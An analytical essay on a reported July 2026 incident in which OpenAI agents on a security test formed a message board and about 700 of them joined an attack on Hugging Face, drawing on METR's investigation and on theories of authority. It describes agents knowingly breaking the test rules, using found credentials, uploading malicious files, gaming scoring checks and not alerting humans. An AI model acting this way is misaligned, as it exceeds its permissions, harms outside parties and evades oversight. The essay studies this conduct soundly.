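On 8 July 2026, a society of AI agents formed inside OpenAI without any researcher planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills, and each was supposed to work alone on its own task. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and one agent that had worked this out left a message asking any other agent that read it for ideas. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board that grew from this request. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were breaking the rules of the test, and many wrote that they knew it.

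Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from METR, an AI safety organisation. Its two investigators worked with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another such organisation, and published their findings on 26 August. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### Founders, successors and coordinators

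Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board, which other agents had started five hours earlier, attracted far fewer. The founding agent doesn't seem to have understood its own part in this. In METR's paraphrase, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were a collective.

About ten hours in, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing allowance introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. (The bracketed word replaces something OpenAI redacted.) The founder, PHASEONE10841, sent its successor a file of notes. PHASEONE[big] decided to build a system for delegating work, and it sent out hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while PHASEONE[big] was active, falling from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. The agents that accepted them often passed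 parts on to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

But PHASEONE[big] did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had first suggested looking for material there, and once the attack was under way, an agent called JAN183411 and several others divided the work into "lanes". PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack and apparently lost interest when they turned up nothing it could use.

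Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the board ended their runs. The attack dwindled, and the next day Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Rules for sharing a board

The agents began their messages with the same two letters, which put the messages at the top of the list other agents saw. This is a convention in David Lewis's sense, because any prefix that sorted to the top would have worked if the others had used it. The agents also labelled messages as questions, answers or results, and signed them with names that usually came from their task numbers.

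The agents used four other words to manage shared property. An *owner* was responsible for a file or a project. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for the time being, STOP to ask them to stop what they were doing, and VETO to block a proposal. There were about 3,800 coordinating messages like these, compared with nearly ten times as many that shared information or ideas.

The mailboxes show how a convention spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it, but nobody used it. Five hours later, a second agent, which had probably not seen the first attempt, found the main list too long and decided to introduce a new convention, asking others to leave replies in its inbox. Minutes later, it tried to leave a reply in a colleague's inbox and found there wasn't one. The colleague soon made one, and the two exchanged messages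 this way. Some hours later, another agent looked at somebody's inbox, decided to use the new convention, and made its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries.

Up to that last step, we could explain the mailboxes without any influence between agents, since copies of one model facing the same cluttered list may well find the same solution. METR identifies the last agent as the first that clearly copied another. After that, the practice spread from one agent to the next, as the line of laundry baskets did among its users.

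The best evidence that some of these practices were rules, not just habits, comes from a small team that kept a shared file. Only the file's owner, B, was allowed to write to it. When the file disappeared and B did not answer, a teammate, D, had a copy. D weighed breaking the single-writer rule against leaving the file missing, and recalled that another agent had once waited for a time and then acted in an emergency. D announced a countdown, restored the file when nobody vetoed this, and reported what it had done. When B came back, it thanked D and said it would hold off writing to the file itself.

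H. L. A. Hart's internal point of view fits this episode fairly well. D treated the rule as a standard for its own conduct, looked for a precedent before making an exception, and gave others a chance to object. In another case, an agent noted that it could keep observing a hold even though many others were violating it. A third agent found that somebody had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, called the culprit reckless or malign, and began reversing the change.

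The rules failed in other cases. One agent proposed a risky step, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, so it went ahead. That silence was no more consent than the board's silence was when the window washer swung in. Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that nobody has measured how often agents followed these conventions or what happened when they didn't. Without those measurements, we can say that some agents treated HOLD as a rule, but not that the message board enforced it.

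On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Another had already reasoned that anyone could post under any name. Some agents therefore adopted digital signatures. Each published a key alongside its name and signed its later messages so that others could check that they came from whoever held that key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. METR found that some agents checked signatures before acting, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking.

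Signatures partly meet Raz's condition that subjects must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. They show that the same agent sent the HOLD messages on Monday and Tuesday, but not that it had any right to tell others to hold.

### How the investigators read the record

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. No person could read them all in that time, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR checked samples but says it had to defer to the agents substantially.

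The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents they studied. According to METR, they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This bias could make the agents look more like a society than they were. It affects the anecdotes more than the counts of keys and signed messages, which come from searching the board itself for fixed patterns.

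OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Much of what readers have is therefore paraphrase, which can't support an argument that depends on an agent's exact words. OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and closed it to research, so researchers can't run the kind of experiment that would best show why an agent acted, such as deleting a promise from its reasoning and seeing whether the agent still keeps it.

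### "We should obey collective"

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, in order to give the others information. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing left and asked them to volunteer. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part. In its reasoning, it wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

The second sentence has become the best-known line of the affair. These agents habitually call themselves "we", and one with plenty of computing left wrote "our own utility maybe already near zero" about itself alone. So KAM1196A was probably telling itself to obey, not speaking for a group that had resolved to. The preceding sentence shows that it was responding to a coordinator's expectation, and there is no sign that the 1,200 agents, or even a dozen of them, had decided anything about KAM1196A. It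 seems to have inferred what the collective wanted from what the coordinator assumed, without any procedure connecting the two.

KAM1196A then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to go ahead, arguing that KAM1196A's own task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". Its message ended with "please honor commit". In its reply to itself, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining computing, then continuity and fairness, then the high value of the result to many others and the low value of its own run. It concluded, "We'll honor."

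This exchange contains nearly every kind of reason that a group can give an agent: a directive, a promise, an appeal to fairness, a benefit to others and the fact that the sacrifice was small. Any one of them might have been enough. KAM1196A reopened the question and weighed the pros and cons for itself, which it would not have done if the directive had worked as a pre-emptive reason. It treated the collective's supposed wish as one consideration among several, which meets Grinbaum's standard for authority but falls short of treating a directive as binding.

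METR reconstructed the other agent's message from two fragments and is not fully confident that they belong together. It also does not know whether KAM1196A went through with the experiment.

A veto provides clearer evidence. An agent that had found a way to send email considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It wondered whether this would count as social engineering, meaning tricking a person into letting an intruder in, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan on that ground. The first agent wrote, "Clear VETO, do not email. Good." METR says the first agent seemed to heed the veto.

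Here one agent asked for a ruling, got a veto and complied. But the veto came from a single agent rather than a group, and it agreed with a doubt the first agent already had. In Enoch's terms, it may only have shown the first agent a reason it already had. An unexplained veto on a matter where the first agent had no doubts would have better tested whether that agent treated a veto itself as a reason to comply.

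Another agent looked to the board for permission to use credentials it had found for an outside company's service. In METR's paraphrase, the agent noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board didn't prohibit using the credentials. This is a case of de facto authority, because the agent consulted the board's rules about something only the credentials' owner could permit.

At least one agent that met the collective declined to join it because it saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes a similar refusal from OpenAI's records, in which an agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". METR describes pressure on reluctant agents but no penalty for refusing.

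Agents rarely refused or otherwise acted on conscience. One noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". The fact that others are doing something can be evidence that it is safe or useful, but it is poor evidence that it is allowed, especially when the others are copies with the same problem. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

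### A hundred agents that joined the attack

A few memorable lines from 1,300 transcripts can't show why agents usually joined the attack, so METR had its AI analysts tag the reasons that 100 of them gave. The sample covers the agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and an agent could have several tags.

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how their task would be scored | 97 |
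| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| A technical aim connected with their own test setup | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, returning favours | 21 |

Twenty-five agents cited an assignment and 21 cited helping others, so at least 54 cited neither. At most three joined without mentioning information about scoring, so at least 22 of the agents that cited an assignment also expected to learn something about how they would be scored. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

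These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 700 agents were obeying a collective will. Most seem to have joined for their own purposes, like passengers who all head for the footbridge because each has a train to catch. But the figures have weaknesses. METR did not have time to inspect the tags carefully. Agents may also leave out motives they take for granted, such as wanting to help other agents after spending two days answering their questions. And the table covers only the decision to join the attack. An agent could join purely for information and still respect every HOLD it came across.

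Accounts of what the agents hoped to gain also differ. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's investigation concluded that the intruder was looking for reference solutions. OpenAI reports that most agents already had the right answer but believed that the scoring included a further check. In both accounts, the agents wanted something for their own tasks.

### What kind of thing "the Board" was

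Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, where messages are stored, from "the Board", an entity he thinks the agents created by using it. He gives four reasons for treating the Board as a social entity on a higher level than its members. It was emergent, because nobody set out to create it. It was persistent, because its conventions and projects outlived particular agents. It was a single entity with different roles inside it, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters. And it was normatively effective, because agents treated its prescriptions as reasons.

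The first claim holds up with one qualification. OpenAI had not planned this team, but it had trained the main model for teamwork. The evidence of persistence is stronger for the conventions than for the projects. The founder's work survived its handover to PHASEONE[big], but that agent had the same task and would have pursued much the same goals without any handover. The attack on Hugging Face faded soon after its coordinators stopped. The signing convention lasted longer. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from the first set, although METR did not study this second wave.

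Roles certainly existed, but it is less certain that they belonged to a single entity. Agents used at least one other board, formed separate teams and sometimes overwrote one another's work. Simon agrees that a social network emerged, with norms and a temporary hierarchy, but thinks the agents are more accurately described as a distribution of responses than as a single actor, since some joined, some directed, some objected and some left.

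The fourth claim matters most for authority, but part of its support is weaker than it looks. Grinbaum cites cases in which agents took their concerns to the board instead of to people and regarded it as a "reasonable authority". That phrase comes from METR's summary of why agents did not alert humans, which reports an AI analyst's claim, not an agent's own words. D's countdown, the heeded veto and the agent that kept to a hold that many others broke are better support because they show what the agents did.

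With that correction, the Board passes the tests for an emergent social entity. Newcomers found conventions in place and passed them on by using them. The conventions also explain behavior that an agent's own task doesn't explain, such as leaving a useful file alone because someone else owned it.

The Board does not pass the tests for a group agent. Grinbaum himself says that it had no unified procedure for forming decisions, no stable membership and no way for anyone to hold it responsible. In Pettit's terms, it had no authorised voice, because nothing determined which coordinator spoke for it when two disagreed. It also fails French's test, since the agents had no agreed way to recognise a decision as the Board's own.

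Once an agent had found a promising way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other work within hours. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time, more than 90% joined the attack, though some only briefly. This could be taken as evidence that the Board itself had beliefs and goals and changed course like an agent, but each of its members had the same problem and read the same news, so each had its own reason to switch. List would say the same of workers on strike, who share an aim without forming an additional agent.

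The Board's most important shared belief was also just its members' belief. The agents were convinced that the scoring included a check that did not exist, and they spent days preparing for it. Simon traces this conviction to a document they had read and to one another's confirmations, and remarks that "the agreement grew without the evidence growing". They were like the nine peers who all relied on one outdated index. The signatures could not expose the mistake because they verified only who was repeating it.

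Some of the small teams come closer to being group agents than the Board does. The team that kept the shared file had an owner, a rule about who could write, precedents for exceptions and a sense of what it had agreed. D weighed the team's wish to wait against what D called a consensus to go ahead. If D had left, another member could have looked up the same precedents and perhaps reached the same decision. METR doesn't describe the team fully enough to settle whether it was a group agent, but a small team is probably a better place to start looking for one in this record than all 1,200 agents.

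None of this gave the Board legitimate authority, and Grinbaum does not claim that it did. OpenAI had given each agent a task and rules for doing it, and had not left it free to use its run for other agents' projects. An agent could not give its run away by promising, just as a clerk cannot sign away the firm's money. A HOLD may have helped the agents carry out their plan more smoothly, but Raz's test is whether a directive helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do, and the agents had no good reason to carry out this plan. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this.

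### Incentives and habits

Perhaps we can explain the board without a social entity, as the work of agents that each did what served their own task. Many had the same impossible problem, and anything one of them learned might help the others. Posting a finding took little effort and might bring back something useful. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives this reading some support. It re-created the situation with a group in which half the agents could not finish their task. A single line of configuration that listed a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none of them passed a key to another agent. We would expect this if agents look for others mainly when they are stuck.

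Self-interest also helps explain who volunteered for the dangerous experiments. Recruiters chose agents that had little computing left or thought their own task was already lost. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew its own attempt minutes before it finished, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what others would learn.

But an agent that risks nothing by running an experiment doesn't benefit from it either. In METR's paraphrase, one agent wrote that it would never see the result and that running the experiment "would be altruistic". METR looked for free-riding, such as agents steering others towards general work while keeping to their own tasks, and didn't notice any. It found only a few explicit trades. The agents helped one another even when they gained nothing by it, quite unlike the models in laboratory games that reasoned well but kept their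 tokens and let others contribute.

Training is the obvious possible explanation for the agents' habit of leaving and answering notes. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration among agents. The model was also in training while agents were using an earlier board, which was equally unplanned. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it if they found it, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes. OpenAI wiped that board in early July, and agents built the new one within days. If notes on the first board ever helped an agent finish a task, training would have rewarded leaving and answering them.

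collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a similar pattern in about 18,000 posts on an almost disused German wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI agents shared answers. The researchers could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so we can learn little about motives from this second case. It does suggest that the behaviour didn't depend on the chance appearance of one particular founder.

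Trained habits explain the cooperative tone of the July board very well, but its particular rules less well. Training may have disposed an agent to respect a colleague's claim to a file, but D can't have learned from training that B owned this file, or that someone had once waited before stepping in. D learned those things from the board.

Acting out of habit is also compatible with acting for a reason, as when a driver brakes at a red light while talking about lunch. We would want to know whether the agents stopped cooperating when the reason lapsed. METR mentions one encouraging case, in which an agent accepted a dangerous experiment, announced it and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat it. Agents that were simply disposed to volunteer would have kept volunteering. However, the one-line configuration in the replication suggests that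 very little is needed to start the cooperation, whatever the reasons for it.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers a different type of account, in which misconduct spreads from agent to agent like an infection. It also cautions that finding the board doesn't explain how the agents first converged on it. To explain that, we would need to give the same impossible tasks to the main model and to one that had never trained alongside such a board, then compare the results. The participants on GPT-5.6 Sol provide a partial comparison, but there were few of them, and they joined after the other model's society was already running.

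### Many agents and one protagonist

Hardly anyone who has heard of these events has read the messages. People know them as a story, and anyone telling it has to say who acted. Grinbaum collects the names the press gave the group within days, including Reuters's "swarm" and Gizmodo's "hierarchical quasi-government". A sentence such as "the collective decided to attack" then describes several hundred separate decisions, made for the reasons in the table above, as if they were one.

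Grinbaum compares this with an ancient Jewish tale about fallen angels. Their leader fears that the others will leave him to take the punishment alone, so two hundred of them swear an oath together on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum calls it a *Hermon moment* when people retell a gradual process as if it had begun with a single founding act. The July record contains no oath. The first message on the main board is the obvious candidate for a founding scene, but it was only a request for help. The conventions that gave the Board its influence came later.

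Some retellings go much further than the record. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, describes three successive secret civilisations, each emerging after the collapse of the last. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* replies that we mustn't take the comparison with people too far. The psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks "swarm" is too weak a word and argues that the agents behaved as a tribe, with shared norms, ideals that called for sacrifice, and institutions that gave the community continuity.

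The institutions Morris describes were less developed than the word suggests, though he is right that ants and starlings don't appoint owners or cite precedents. The signatures, meant to stop impersonation, appeared on the last of the five days, and 19 of the 1,200 agents had published keys by the end of that day. Morris also interprets the agents' attempts to improve the record of their conduct as managing their reputation, as human communities do. But in the reasoning METR saw, the agents were always trying to pass an automated check and never considered how people would remember them.

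Bariach and Law (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*. They argue that AI agents don't yet have the norms, reputations and laws that give people reason to restrain themselves, and they warn that a collective of well-behaved agents may still behave badly. The July board had more norms than this view allows, but those norms protected the agents' shared files and projects. Apart from an occasional veto, they did nothing to protect Hugging Face. Hadfield and Weingast's model predicts this gap, because a group's rules have to serve only those whose help the group needs to enforce them.

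Storytelling by journalists can't explain everything in the record. D, for example, waited out its countdown without a journalist making it do so. But the agents told the story too. The founder was already calling the others a collective when all they had in common was a list of messages, and the language models behind them had learned words such as "team", "veto" and "sacrifice" from human writing. KAM1196A may have written "collective" to name something that constrained it, or because that word usually comes next in stories of this kind. Both explanations are probably partly true.

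Grinbaum worries mainly that the single protagonist draws attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. They also made decisions, and theirs are easier to trace. On 27 June, eleven days before the founder's request for help, OpenAI's security staff followed up an alert and found that agents in an earlier run of the same test were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
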